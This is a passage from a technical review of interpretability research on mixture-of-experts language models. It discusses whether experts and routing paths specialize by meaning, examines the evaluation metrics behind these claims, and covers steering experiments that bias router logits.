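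This is a good reason to doubt that experts divide text by subject, but they could still divide it in other coherent ways. One expert could receive the numbers in every text and another the punctuation, which would balance the load within each text without mixing unrelated kinds of token. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to the two models in the study. Lasy and colleagues note that OLMoE's batches contained 4 million tokens and that OpenAI hasn't reported the batch size for gpt-oss.

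Toy models suggest that how often an expert runs depends on which features are present in the input. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes models with 100 artificial features and ten experts. Experts that represented more features separately usually ran less often on arbitrary inputs, but much more often when those features were present. The features have no meanings, so these results can't show whether an expert's features would be related.

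### Counting clusters of meaning

To test the hypotheses, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's selection. They used a language model to describe each feature and a clustering program to sort the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. They then counted how many groups each expert's 20 features fell into.

| | Average number of groups |
|---|---|
| Their prediction for one coherent domain | 1 |
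| OLMoE, layer 15 | 10.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b, layer 20 | 11.3 |
| Random features, 50 equal groups | 16.6 |
| Every feature in a different group | 20 |

If the 20 features were assigned to the 50 groups at random, each group would have a 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, chance of receiving none. On average, 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, groups would receive at least one. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts keep some coherence but mostly cover unrelated kinds of token.

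The prediction of 1 is too strict. With 50 groups, anatomy, diseases and drugs could easily fall into three separate groups, so even a purely medical expert might score 3 or more. The random value may also be too high, because it assumes groups of equal size. Suppose ten large groups each hold 8% of the features and 40 small ones each hold 0.5%. Twenty random features would then fall into about 11.9 groups on average. That is close to the observed values, so the experts would be barely more coherent than random sets. Drawing random sets of 20 from the real features would give a better baseline.

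Other results in the study are less informative. Prediction improved when the classifiers used more of each token's features, with F1 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b rising from 0.28 with one feature to 0.79 with 128. But an expert that receives only medical tokens could also depend on many features. In the test on sources in the Pile described earlier, most experts received each source at close to its normal rate. This is evidence only against experts that specialize in whole sources, such as GitHub.

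### Giving each feature to only one expert

The way Lasy and colleagues select features could have inflated the number of groups. They assign each feature to at most one expert, generally the one it supports most, so that the lists show how experts differ.

Suppose experts A and B both respond to anatomy, diseases and drugs, but A responds slightly more strongly to all three. All three features go on A's list, and B's list fills up with weaker ones, such as spices and closing brackets. B then looks like a mixture of unrelated kinds even if most of its tokens are medical. Such competition is likely in gpt-oss-20b, which sends every token to four experts, so a feature will often support more than one of them.

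The effect may be small, since the 32 experts' lists hold only 640 of the 131,072 features, and B's list could probably include other medical ones. Lasy and colleagues don't report a count without the rule, which would show how much the rule matters.

### From features to a description

RouterInterp is also the name of the method that Lasy and colleagues developed for describing experts. It has three steps.

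It first finds the features that help each expert get selected, using the expert's margin:

margin = the expert's logit − the k-th highest logit among the other experts

The layer selects an expert when its margin is positive. In the toy router, the hidden state (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2, and k is 2. The second-highest logit among the experts other than expert 1 is 1, so expert 1's margin is 2 − 1 = 1. If a "river" feature contributes (2, 0) to the hidden state, removing it leaves (0, 1), which gives logits of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Expert 1's margin falls to −1, so the feature had added 2 to the margin.

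In a real model, the method estimates this change from the gradient instead of removing each feature. It averages each feature's positive contributions over tokens that reach the expert and subtracts the average over tokens that don't, so a feature that supports the expert equally on both kinds of token scores 0. The method keeps 45 features per expert.

Next, it collects passages in which each feature is active, some where the token goes to the expert and some where it doesn't. Finally, a language model reads these passages and writes one description of the expert, merging features that show the same pattern.

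Lasy and colleagues scored each description by giving it to another language model, along with 15 passages containing tokens routed to the expert and 85 containing none. Each passage had highlighted tokens, and the model judged whether any of them fitted the description. The table gives average F1 scores.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
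| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description based on whole passages, without features | 0.42 | – |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The token lists are a weak comparison because they rank tokens by raw count, which favours common words. The comparison with whole passages is better evidence that the features help. Descriptions without the features found more of the real cases (81% against 64%) but were right less often when they predicted a match (30% against 47%).

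### What a score of 0.49 means

F1 depends heavily on how many of the test passages are positive. A scorer that always answers yes finds every real case, so its recall is 1 and its precision is the share of positive passages. With 15 positives in 100, its F1 is

2 × 0.15 × 1 / (0.15 + 1) = 0.26

With equal numbers of positives and negatives, it is

2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

The token list's score of 0.30 on gpt-oss-20b is therefore hardly better than answering yes every time. A score of 0.49 is clearly better but still leaves many errors. At 64% recall and 47% precision, a description would match about ten of the 15 positive passages, but also about 11 of the 85 negative ones.

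The same error rates would look much better on a balanced test. With ten passages of each kind, the description would catch 6.4 positives and accept 1.3 negatives on average, for an F1 of about 0.72 instead of 0.54. (This is higher than the reported 0.49 because it uses average precision and recall instead of averaging the experts' separate F1 scores.)

The negative passages may also be unusual. If an expert received one token in eight independently of the text, only about 1% of 32-token passages would contain no token sent to it. Such passages may come from very different kinds of text, which would make them easier to reject.

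### Experts as task specialists

In April 2026, Herbst and colleagues were more optimistic about describing experts. They concluded that experts perform narrow tasks and argued that experts become easier to interpret as routing gets sparser, meaning the router selects a smaller share of them.

They first studied individual neurons in six mixture-of-experts models and six ordinary ones. They trained probes to detect 58 concepts, such as verbs or LaTeX fractions, using between one and 64 neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, the model hasn't spread the concept over many neurons. Single neurons in experts detected concepts much better than single neurons in ordinary models, and the models with the sparsest routing did best.

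Base rates could explain part of this result. The researchers balanced each concept's examples but then kept only the tokens that reached the expert in question. If 90% of those tokens are verbs, a probe that always predicts "verb" has an F1 of 0.95, which reflects what the router sends to the expert more than what the expert's neurons do. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples afterwards, the scores mix the two. They also report the best expert for each concept, out of 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 1,024 in OLMoE, so models with sparser routing can have more chances of a high score by luck.

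*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) found that the output of a standard mixture-of-experts layer was harder to interpret than that of an ordinary layer. The study scored how well a description of each output entry fitted that entry's examples, and corrected for descriptions that also fitted other entries. The mixture-of-experts model scored 0.27 and the ordinary one 0.38. This doesn't contradict a result about neurons inside experts, because all the selected experts add their outputs into the same entries.

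Herbst and colleagues then had a language model describe whole experts. For each expert, they ranked passages by how strongly the expert changed the hidden state, and gave the language model 20 of the top 40 and the next tokens that the expert promoted. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8 on a test with ten positive and ten negative passages. For example, one expert in OLMoE's last layer closes brackets in LaTeX, and one in the layer before completes terms from role-playing games.

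These experts receive much more varied tokens than they promote. The researchers divided the vocabulary into clusters and compared each expert's tokens with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 for no difference to 1. With 5,000 clusters, the LaTeX expert scored 0.07 for the tokens it received and 0.35 for those it promoted. With ten clusters, both scores were below 0.05. The researchers take the increase with finer clusters as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks, but such scores tend to rise with the number of clusters because merging clusters can hide differences but not create them. The low scores with ten clusters are better evidence that experts don't specialize in broad domains.

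They also tested their descriptions of 30 experts in OLMoE by having a language model write new sentences that should activate each expert, such as "Drinking the blue elixir will restore 50", where the next word should be "mana". In most cases, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. Since OLMoE selects only eight experts, this shows little more than that the router chose the expert, but it did so far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance.

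Herbst and colleagues count it as further support that the expert did not run 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. But a randomly chosen expert would not run for 87.5% of tokens, so the experts seem to have run about as often as usual on text unrelated to their descriptions, as they would if they also handled other kinds of token.

### How far the two accounts conflict

Both groups reject the idea that experts specialize in broad subjects. They disagree about whether one short description can cover a whole expert, and much of that disagreement comes from how they chose passages. Herbst and colleagues took both their descriptions and their positive test passages from the 40 passages where the expert had its strongest effect. Lasy and colleagues tested descriptions on passages that the router sent to the expert, however weak its effect.

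Suppose an expert has its strongest effect on LaTeX brackets, but only a fifth of its tokens are LaTeX brackets. The description "closes LaTeX brackets" could score 1.0 on the strongest passages. On ordinary passages it would cover only a fifth of the real cases, so its F1 would be 0.33 even with perfect precision. When Lasy and colleagues applied the other team's method to OLMoE, it scored 0.31 on average, and 19% of the experts scored exactly 0 because their descriptions were too narrow. Their scorer was also stricter, so the choice of passages doesn't explain the whole difference.

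The wider sample is more relevant to which tokens a router groups together, because it includes the tokens on which the expert does little. The narrower sample is better for finding an expert's main effect on the output. Herbst and colleagues don't claim that experts have only one role, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that seemingly unrelated tokens might share an expert because they need similar processing. If so, an expert could have a coherent task even when its inputs look unrelated.

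Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found both patterns in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the layer's output, which is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, so they could calculate how much each expert contributed to each feature. They described each expert by the features for which it supplied at least 20% of the total on average. This avoids the problem of assigning a feature to only one expert when several share it.

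Most experts had a few themes. For one expert, 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java, compared with 1.9% for the other experts, and another expert mainly handled geometry. But the researchers chose the Java expert as one of four examples. More than a dozen of the layer's 128 experts have labels that join apparently unrelated themes, such as algorithms and fitness, competitive programming and *Star Wars*, or Christian theology and role-playing games.

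Some of these themes would be hard to see from the tokens alone. The most prominent tokens routed to the algorithms-and-fitness expert were function words such as "the" and "of". One of its features was active on the symbol "<=", but only in the loop condition of a binary search.

Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, compared with 32 in gpt-oss-20b and 64 in OLMoE, so each expert has fewer micro-domains to cover. This could explain why Qwen3's experts seem more coherent, and would fit both Lasy and colleagues' counting argument and the link Herbst and colleagues found with sparser routing. But Zhuo and colleagues, like Herbst and colleagues, measured experts' effects on the output, which may also make experts look more coherent than their inputs are. Running both methods on the same layer would show how much of the difference comes from the model.

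### Specialization during training

*Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* uses sparse autoencoder features to calculate a Semantic Specialization Index, which measures how strongly experts specialize by meaning. The index doesn't rise or fall steadily during training, and it doesn't keep rising as models get better at predicting text. The study suggests that specialization has a best level, beyond which more doesn't help. The relationship alone doesn't establish this, because specialization and performance could both change with training without one affecting the other.

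*Output Dilution* (2026) found almost no specialization for moral content at any stage of training. It trained a probe for each expert to detect moral content in 11 saved copies of OLMoE. After 0.4% of training, the probes in the best layer were right 92.1% of the time on average. In all 11 copies, accuracy in that layer was almost equal across experts, with a Gini coefficient between 0.012 and 0.018. This need not conflict with the index, which covers many kinds of meaning. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean that the router sends moral content to all experts equally often, since an expert that rarely receives it could still process it in a way that a probe can detect.

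## Reading the whole path instead of one expert

Two tokens that share an expert in one layer may go to different experts in the next. The tokens that follow one sequence of experts can therefore share a clear theme even if each expert receives several unrelated kinds of token. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey argue that researchers should interpret these sequences, or paths, instead of single experts.

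### How coarse choices combine

Lasy and colleagues found an expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b that receives both injuries and electronic components. Suppose layer 13 sends the injuries to an expert that also receives cooking terms, and the components to an expert that also receives dates. Tokens that pass through both the layer 12 expert and the cooking expert are then mostly injury words, although neither expert has a single theme. The path separates injuries from components only because layer 13 groups tokens differently from layer 12.

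Each layer of gpt-oss-20b has 32 experts, so if a path is a token's top expert in each of nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 3.5 × 10¹³, possible paths. Four layers could give every token in the model's vocabulary of about 201,000 its own path, since 32⁴ is about a million. A nine-layer path is therefore long enough to record a token's meaning, its identity or both, but we can't tell which from the number of possible paths.

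Real paths are far from random. If 10 million tokens chose among the 3.5 × 10¹³ paths independently and evenly, we would expect only one or two pairs of tokens to share a path. Ye and colleagues collected about that many tokens and report thousands of groups.

Longer paths separate tokens too finely to form groups. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* reports that in a model with 24 layers of 16 experts, 7.18 million tokens took 6.26 million different paths, so at least 74% of the tokens must have taken a path that no other token took. The study concludes that tokens concentrate in a small fraction of the 10²⁹ possible paths, but 7.18 million tokens could only cover a small fraction of them, however they were routed.

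Many of these fine distinctions may not affect the model's accuracy. The same study trained a model whose neighbouring layers share a router and, early in training, restricted it to its 500 most common paths. Its average accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 48.7% without the restriction.

### What the router can and cannot read

Because the hidden state x has far more entries than the router matrix W has rows, many different hidden states produce the same logits. Ye and colleagues use this to split the hidden state into a part that determines the logits and a part that has no effect on them.

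They use singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a direction in the hidden state, and all the v's have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Each u is a pattern of logits across the experts, and each σ is a positive number that measures how strongly the router responds to that direction. The number of pieces, r, is at most the number of experts. Multiplying by the hidden state gives

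W x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ · x)uᵣ

The logits thus depend on x only through the r numbers v₁ · x to vᵣ · x. The readable part is the vector that these numbers describe, and the unreadable part is everything else:

x_read = (v₁ · x)v₁ + … + (vᵣ · x)vᵣ

x_unread = x − x_read

Since x_unread is perpendicular to every v, W x_unread = 0.

We can illustrate this by adding a third entry to the hidden states of the four-expert example and giving it zero weight in the router. The router's rows become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 0). The decomposition finds two directions, roughly (0.85, 0.53, 0) and (−0.53, 0.85, 0), which span the first two entries and exclude the third.

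| Hidden state | Readable part | Unreadable part | Logits | Selected experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | 2, 1, 3, −2 | 3 and 1 |
| (2, 1, −40) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −40) | 2, 1, 3, −2 | 3 and 1 |
| (1, 2, 5) | (1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 5) | 1, 2, 3, −1 | 3 and 2 |

In a real model, the unreadable directions usually combine several entries of the hidden state. For example, a router with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) uses all three entries, but adding (1, 1, −1) to the hidden state changes neither logit.

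The selected experts and later attention stages process the whole hidden state, so the part that one router can't read may still affect which experts the next router picks.

The readable part can also include information that raises every expert's logit equally, as in the load-balancing example, and so doesn't affect which experts are selected. Labzin and colleagues remove such effects by subtracting the average row from every row before the decomposition. *RARE* (2026) uses the split to change a model's behaviour by editing only the part of the hidden state that the router can't read.

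### What each part contains

Ye and colleagues applied the split to six models. The table's last column gives the largest share of the hidden state's dimensions that the readable part can occupy.

| Model | Entries in hidden state | Experts per layer | Maximum readable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 128 | 6.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2,880 | 32 | 1.1% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 4,096 | 128 | 3.1% |
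| OLMoE | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Granite-4-Tiny | 1,536 | 62 | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2,048 | 64 | 3.1% |

They trained probes on each part to predict the token's top expert in the same layer and in the next one. These are the approximate accuracies:

| Part | Same layer | Next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 99% | 35% |
| Unreadable | 67% | 65–75% |

The 99% is a check on the method, because the readable part determines the logits. The unreadable part doesn't influence the current expert but can still predict it, because the two parts are correlated. In the toy example, if the third entry were always 2.5 times the first, a probe could calculate the first from the third.

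Ye and colleagues interpret the second column as a hand-off, in which experts use the unreadable part to prepare what the next router will read. Their claim that the readable part contains almost no information about the next expert is too strong, since it predicts that expert better than random guessing, which would be right 1% to 3% of the time with 32 to 128 experts. Labzin and colleagues also used the current layer's readable part to predict the next layer's. In four models, linear predictions fitted separately to each pair of layers explained 49% to 79% of its variance.

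Earlier layers also add information that the latest expert selection doesn't capture. Li, Tahara and Sei (2026), in *Beyond the Previous Layer*, predicted the router logits in layer 12 of OLMoE from earlier expert selections. The selections in layer 11 explained 60% of the variance, and those in all eleven earlier layers explained 67%. In another model, JetMoE, using four earlier layers instead of one raised the explained variance from 21% to 35% at one depth and from 14% to 34% at another.

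Ye and colleagues also found that the readable part changes much more between neighbouring layers than the unreadable part, whose cosine similarity from one layer to the next mostly settles between 0.75 and 0.90. They describe the readable part as rotating, but two routers that read different directions would have dissimilar readable parts even if the hidden state didn't change. The result is better evidence that successive routers read different things, which must be true for paths to be more specific than experts.

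Finally, they tested both parts for information about language, token ID and position in the text. In every layer of all six models, the unreadable part contained more of it. The difference was largest in the middle layers. This fits *What MoE Routing Controls* (Athmaram, Rao and Ma, 2026), which found that only three of 16 middle layers in Qwen3 separate languages, though it measured this at a single token position.

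The comparison favours the unreadable part because it has at least 15 times as many dimensions. A probe trained on a few random directions would also find less information about language than one trained on nearly the whole hidden state. Comparing the readable part with random parts of the same size would show whether routers avoid these properties. Hayashi and colleagues found that token identity, at least, still affects routing in the middle layers of Qwen3.5.

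### Three uses of the colon

For their best-known example, Ye and colleagues had language models write texts that used a colon in one of three ways: in a type annotation in code ("name: string"), before a list or explanation, or in a clock time (09:30). They plotted the top expert at each of Qwen3's 48 layers for 500 colons. The three uses followed visibly different paths, although the token ID was always the same. The experts are arranged to reduce line crossings, but the arrangement is the same in all three plots, so it can't have created the difference.

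Athmaram and colleagues report that the three uses go to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined. They also forced colons from one path onto another.

This shows that token ID doesn't determine the path, but not that the colon's function does. A colon in a clock time follows a digit, and a type annotation appears in code, so a router that responded to the previous token, or only separated code from prose, could produce similar plots. Python allows a stricter test because the same variable name can come before a colon in a type annotation or a dictionary.

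### Words that share a path

Ye and colleagues then grouped about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens by their exact path through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b, counting only the top expert in each layer. They chose these layers because language, token ID and position are least readable there. Here are some of the groups.

| Theme | Some of the tokens |
|---|---|
| Exhibitions | Exhibition, Showcase, 展览 (exhibition) |
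| Abroad | overseas, 海外 (overseas), 境外 (outside the border) |
| Fats and sugar | cholesterol, sugar, 血脂 (blood lipids), grasa (Spanish for "fat") |
| Brands | Adidas, McDonald, 联想 (Lenovo) |

Surface form can't explain these groups, since the words have different token IDs and often different scripts. Antoine and colleagues found that paths also contain information about part of speech, but that alone can't explain the groups either, because "exhibition" and "cholesterol" are both nouns and appear in different ones. The examples are good evidence that words with related meanings can share a path across languages. They don't show that the path depends on context, because a word and its translation may have similar hidden states in most sentences.

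A group of tokens with the same path could have a clear theme and still leave out most tokens with that theme. Athmaram and colleagues measured how often tokens from religious contexts agree on a top expert in Qwen3, and found an average of 47% per layer, compared with 19% for generic tokens. If the layers were independent, only 0.47⁹, or about 0.1%, of the religious tokens would go to the most common expert in each of nine layers. The true share is probably higher because the layers are correlated, but a concept's tokens are still likely to be scattered over many paths.

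### Do paths have single meanings?

Ye and colleagues say that their examples represent thousands of similarly coherent groups, but they don't report scores for the exact paths. Their numerical test uses clusters instead, because the unreadable part has no expert choices from which to form a path. They used k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of clusters, to divide the tokens in each layer into 32 clusters. They did this separately for the readable part, the unreadable part and the whole hidden state, then grouped tokens that fell into the same cluster in each of the nine layers.

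They sampled 100 of these groups for each version and discarded the roughly 5% that an automated scorer rated uninterpretable. Then they counted how many different token IDs appeared among ten tokens from each remaining group.

| Vectors clustered | Average number of different token IDs |
|---|---|
| Readable part | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | 1.4 |
| Unreadable part | 1.1 |

Groups based on the unreadable part are almost entirely repetitions of one token. Groups based on the readable part are more varied, and about as many of them pass the screening. This supports the idea that the readable part puts less weight on surface form. Counting token IDs may overstate the variety of words, though, since "Exhibition" and "exhibitions" can have different IDs. A small random part of the hidden state might also produce more varied groups, because it could lose the details that distinguish tokens.

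The test is weaker evidence about whether each group has a single meaning. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that a sparse autoencoder feature with five unrelated meanings can get a high automated interpretability score if its description lists all five. The same could happen with a group of tokens. The variety of tokens in a group doesn't settle the question either, because a random set of tokens would be more varied than any of these groups.

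A better test would be to show people ten tokens in context, nine from one path and one from another, and ask them to find the odd one out. Repeating this with single experts would test the other half of the claim, that paths have clearer meanings than experts. The difference could be smaller than Ye and colleagues suggest, because Herbst and colleagues found descriptions that scored well for most single experts, at least on the passages where those experts had their strongest effects.

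### Recovering text from expert selections

Nuriyev and Kulp recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages from gpt-oss-20b's expert selections alone. This suggests that paths record more than meaning, since it should be hard to tell which words a text contains from its meaning alone. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that anyone who runs such a model should consider its expert selections as sensitive as the text.

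The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Nuriyev and Kulp used much more of the routing record. They used all four experts selected in each of the 24 layers, including the early and late layers where Ye and colleagues found more information about surface form in the readable part. There are 35,960 possible sets of four, so one layer's set can contain up to 15.1 bits, compared with 5 for the top expert alone. Identifying one token in the vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits. Nine top experts provide at most 45 bits, while Nuriyev and Kulp's estimates for the 24 layers add up to 206, though much of that is repetition between layers or information about context.

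Neighbouring tokens also help identify a token. "Overseas", 海外 and 境外 share a path, but only "overseas" is likely in an English sentence. Without the neighbouring tokens' selections, accuracy was 63.1%.

Nuriyev and Kulp also found that selections in layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information, while those around layer 11 share less with either early or late layers. This fits the idea that the middle layers group tokens differently. But Nuriyev and Kulp didn't try to recover text from only some of the layers. Recovering text from just the top expert in layers 8 to 16 would test Ye and colleagues' claim directly. If those paths mostly reflect meaning, accuracy should fall sharply and many of the mistakes should be synonyms or translations.

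### Routes as text embeddings

Routing can also represent a whole text. A text embedding is a vector calculated so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, which is useful for searching and sorting documents. Li and Zhou (2024), in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model For Free*, made one by joining the routing weights from every layer:

e = [g⁽¹⁾; g⁽²⁾; …; g⁽ᴸ⁾]

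Here g⁽ˡ⁾ lists the softmax weights of all the experts in layer l, including those the layer doesn't select. For OLMoE, with 16 layers of 64 experts, e has 1,024 entries. Li and Zhou used only the weights for the last token, which worked better than averaging over the text.

They compared this embedding with the last token's final hidden state on six types of task, such as classifying texts and judging whether two sentences are similar. They also combined the two by adding their similarity scores. In some runs, they prompted the model to give the meaning of the sentence in one word. The table gives average scores out of 100.

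| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | no | 35.4 | 35.9 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | no | 35.2 | 29.5 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE | no | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE | yes | 42.3 | 44.0 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | yes | 51.7 | 42.1 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | yes | 53.7 | 42.4 | 55.2 |

With the prompt, every text ends in the same token, so a router that responded only to token identity would give all texts the same embedding. But the similarity of the routing weights correlated with the reference similarity ratings for sentence pairs, at 0.52 to 0.60 on average. The last token's route must therefore reflect the preceding sentence, though it may reflect the sentence's vocabulary as well as its meaning.

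Li and Zhou suggest that routing weights are better than hidden states at recognising paraphrases. In one of their examples, the weights matched a sentence about avoiding a catastrophe with one about preventing a disaster, while the hidden state did not. The hidden state did better on a pair of sentences that differed mainly in whether a time was written "5.30 p.m" or "17h30". Ye and colleagues propose that routing helps because it removes surface features. If that were the main reason, routing weights should be good at clustering texts by topic, but they did worse than hidden states on the clustering tasks in all three models, with and without the prompt.

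Using hidden states from all layers did not help DeepSeekMoE in the sentence-similarity tests. With the prompt, its average score was 55.0 for hidden states from all layers, 60.4 for the last layer's hidden state and 61.2 for routing weights. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that combining routing weights with the hidden state helps because the weights come from every layer and the hidden state only from the last.

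*Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reverses the approach by retraining routers so that examples with similar task embeddings get similar routing weights. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) returned to the final hidden state for document search in *Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Can Be Strong and Efficient Retrievers*. They trained the experts for the task but left the routers unchanged, which had worked better in preliminary experiments.

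## Changing the route to test what it does

Suppose a layer sends most religious words to one expert. That expert might push the model's predictions towards religion, or it might process those words much as any other expert would. Researchers can't tell which from a record of routes, because religious content in the hidden state can affect both the route and the prediction. To find out what the route does, they have to change it and keep the hidden state the same.

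Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether routing statistics predict how much an expert matters. They used four statistics of the kind developers use to choose which experts to delete, such as how often the router selects each one. For 200 tokens in each of five layers, they removed the active expert with the highest value, then the one with the lowest, and compared the increases in prediction error. None of the statistics reliably predicted which expert mattered more in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE or DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

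One reason may be that a single layer often makes little difference. In the tested early and middle layers of OLMoE, removing seven of a token's eight experts raised its perplexity by less than 9% on average, compared with 54% in the last layer. However, these figures cover only the prediction made at the same token, and an early expert can also affect later tokens through attention.

### Adding a bias to a router logit

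A simple way to change a route is to add a constant to one expert's logit before selection. In the toy router, the hidden state (2, 1) has logits of 2, 1, 3 and −2, so the layer selects experts 3 and 1. Adding 3 to expert 2's logit raises it to 4, so the layer selects experts 2 and 3 instead, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The experts still receive the same hidden state, so any change in the layer's output comes from the selection and the weights.

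The load-balancing biases described earlier affect only which experts are selected, but this bias also affects the gate weight. With a bias of 8, expert 2 would have a weight of 0.998, and the other selected expert would contribute almost nothing.

Promoting or suppressing experts in this way can shift a model's behaviour. Bandarkar and colleagues had found that models do better in languages they route similarly to English. To test whether the shared experts help, they promoted middle-layer experts that were unusually active on English mathematics or medical texts while three models answered questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 percentage points in mathematics and by 0.7 to 1.0 in medicine. Promoting experts slightly outside the middle layers made the models worse. These results are better evidence that shared experts help than the original correlation was, but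 the researchers tuned the strength of the intervention for each model, which may account for part of such small gains.

### Forcing a colon onto another path

Athmaram and colleagues added biases in many layers at once to force tokens in Qwen3-30B-A3B onto a chosen expert path. To build a path, they ran a few typical tokens through the model and picked the expert that ranked first most often at each layer. While the model generated text, they added 8 to that expert's logit in each chosen layer, usually layers 16 to 31. The router still chose the other seven experts.

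Any large change to routing might disturb the output, so the control for each path was another path that received the same bias but used an expert drawn at random at each layer.

The first test used the colon. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* had reported that colons naturally follow different paths in type annotations and clock times. The test forced type-annotation colons onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39.

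| Path | Share of digits in the generated text |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.09 |
| Clock time | 0.79 |
| Random | 0.02 |

Where the model would normally have written a Python type such as "int", it wrote strings such as "040610000061". The choice of experts can therefore change the text. But twelve digits in a row aren't a clock time, so the path may promote digits in general. Athmaram and colleagues report a 44-fold increase in the share of digits over the random path, which had reduced that share. The increase over the unchanged model is about ninefold.

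### Forcing text towards a topic

Athmaram and colleagues built the path from Chinese religious words and measured the probability of English ones, which share no tokens with them. They did this because a path might raise the probability of the words it was built from without having any wider connection to religion. They also measured a second list of English words that they had not used in developing the path.

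On 60 neutral prompts, such as "Let me tell you about", the path made English religion words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did, and words on the second list 12.4 times as likely. None of 30 random paths had as large an effect. But the generated text hardly changed. A path for money also raised the probability of money words, but these words made up about 1% of the generated text, no more than with a random path.

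Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits appear in the generated text because each digit makes another more likely. Forcing only the first four generated tokens onto the clock-time path raised the share of digits to 0.60, which supports this explanation. They did not test whether religion words lack the same effect.

The size of the probabilities may be enough to explain the difference. The probability of religion words rose sevenfold, but only from 0.12% to 0.83%. A model that samples words according to their probability would then start a religion word about once every 120 tokens, and one that always picks the most likely word would almost never write one. Clock-time tokens reached a probability of about 46% in a similar test. The sevenfold figure may also overstate the effect, because the unchanged model gave religion words a probability of 0.29% in another test, and the increase from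 that baseline is only about threefold.

### Nine concepts and four models

Athmaram and colleagues tried nine concepts, and only religion and money had strong effects, 20 and 6.3 times that of the random path. Law had a weak effect (2.4 times) that disappeared on its second word list. Medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion and time had no reliable effect.

Neither the distinctiveness of a concept's words nor their rarity explained the differences (both correlations were 0.11). With nine concepts, though, only a correlation above about 0.67 would be statistically significant.

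Compared with a random path, the religion path multiplied the odds of religion words by about 13, but the nature path also multiplied them by about 5 and made nature words less likely. A random path is too weak a control for claims about meaning, because a path built for an unrelated concept can have much of the same effect.

The results varied even more between models.

| Model | Concepts with their own path, out of six | Probability of religion words, relative to a random path |
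|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE | 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues interpret the DeepSeek-V2-Lite result as no effect, although religion words were less likely than with a random path. They suggest that steering works when a concept has its own path, but steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE than in OLMoE, where more concepts had their own paths. They also suspect that DeepSeek's shared experts weaken the effect. Qwen1.5-MoE also has a shared expert, so shared experts can't be the whole explanation.

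Part of the difference comes from how the models calculate gate weights. Qwen3 rescales the selected weights to add up to one, but OLMoE doesn't, so the bias raised OLMoE's total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98. With this bias, the clock-time path had no effect on OLMoE's share of digits. Restoring the original total raised the share from 0.04 to 0.28, although only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

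### The expert or its gate weight?

In ordinary use, Qwen3's top expert has a gate weight of about 0.42. The bias raised this to about 0.96, leaving 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. The effect could therefore depend on giving one expert more weight than any expert normally has. For the clock-time path, a bias of 6 already made the target the top expert at every steered layer, but raising it to 8 still increased the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.14 to 0.46.

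The random path received the same bias, so dominance by just any expert can't explain the results. Athmaram and colleagues also found that religion words were 3.7 times as likely with the religion experts as with others that the router selects equally often, and 6.6 times as likely as with others whose outputs are equally large.

To test whether the effect also occurs at ordinary weights, the researchers set the religion expert's weight directly. At a weight of 0.42, religion words were 3.45 times as likely as in the unchanged model. At 0.125, the weight each expert would have if all eight were weighted equally, there was no effect.

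This doesn't fully settle the question, because the layer rescaled the weights afterwards. The expert's final weight was 0.55 in the first case and 0.27 in the second, so the natural value of 0.42 lies between a weight with a clear effect and one with none. The experiment also promoted a religion expert in 16 layers at once, and few religious tokens would naturally follow that whole path.

### Experts in natural use

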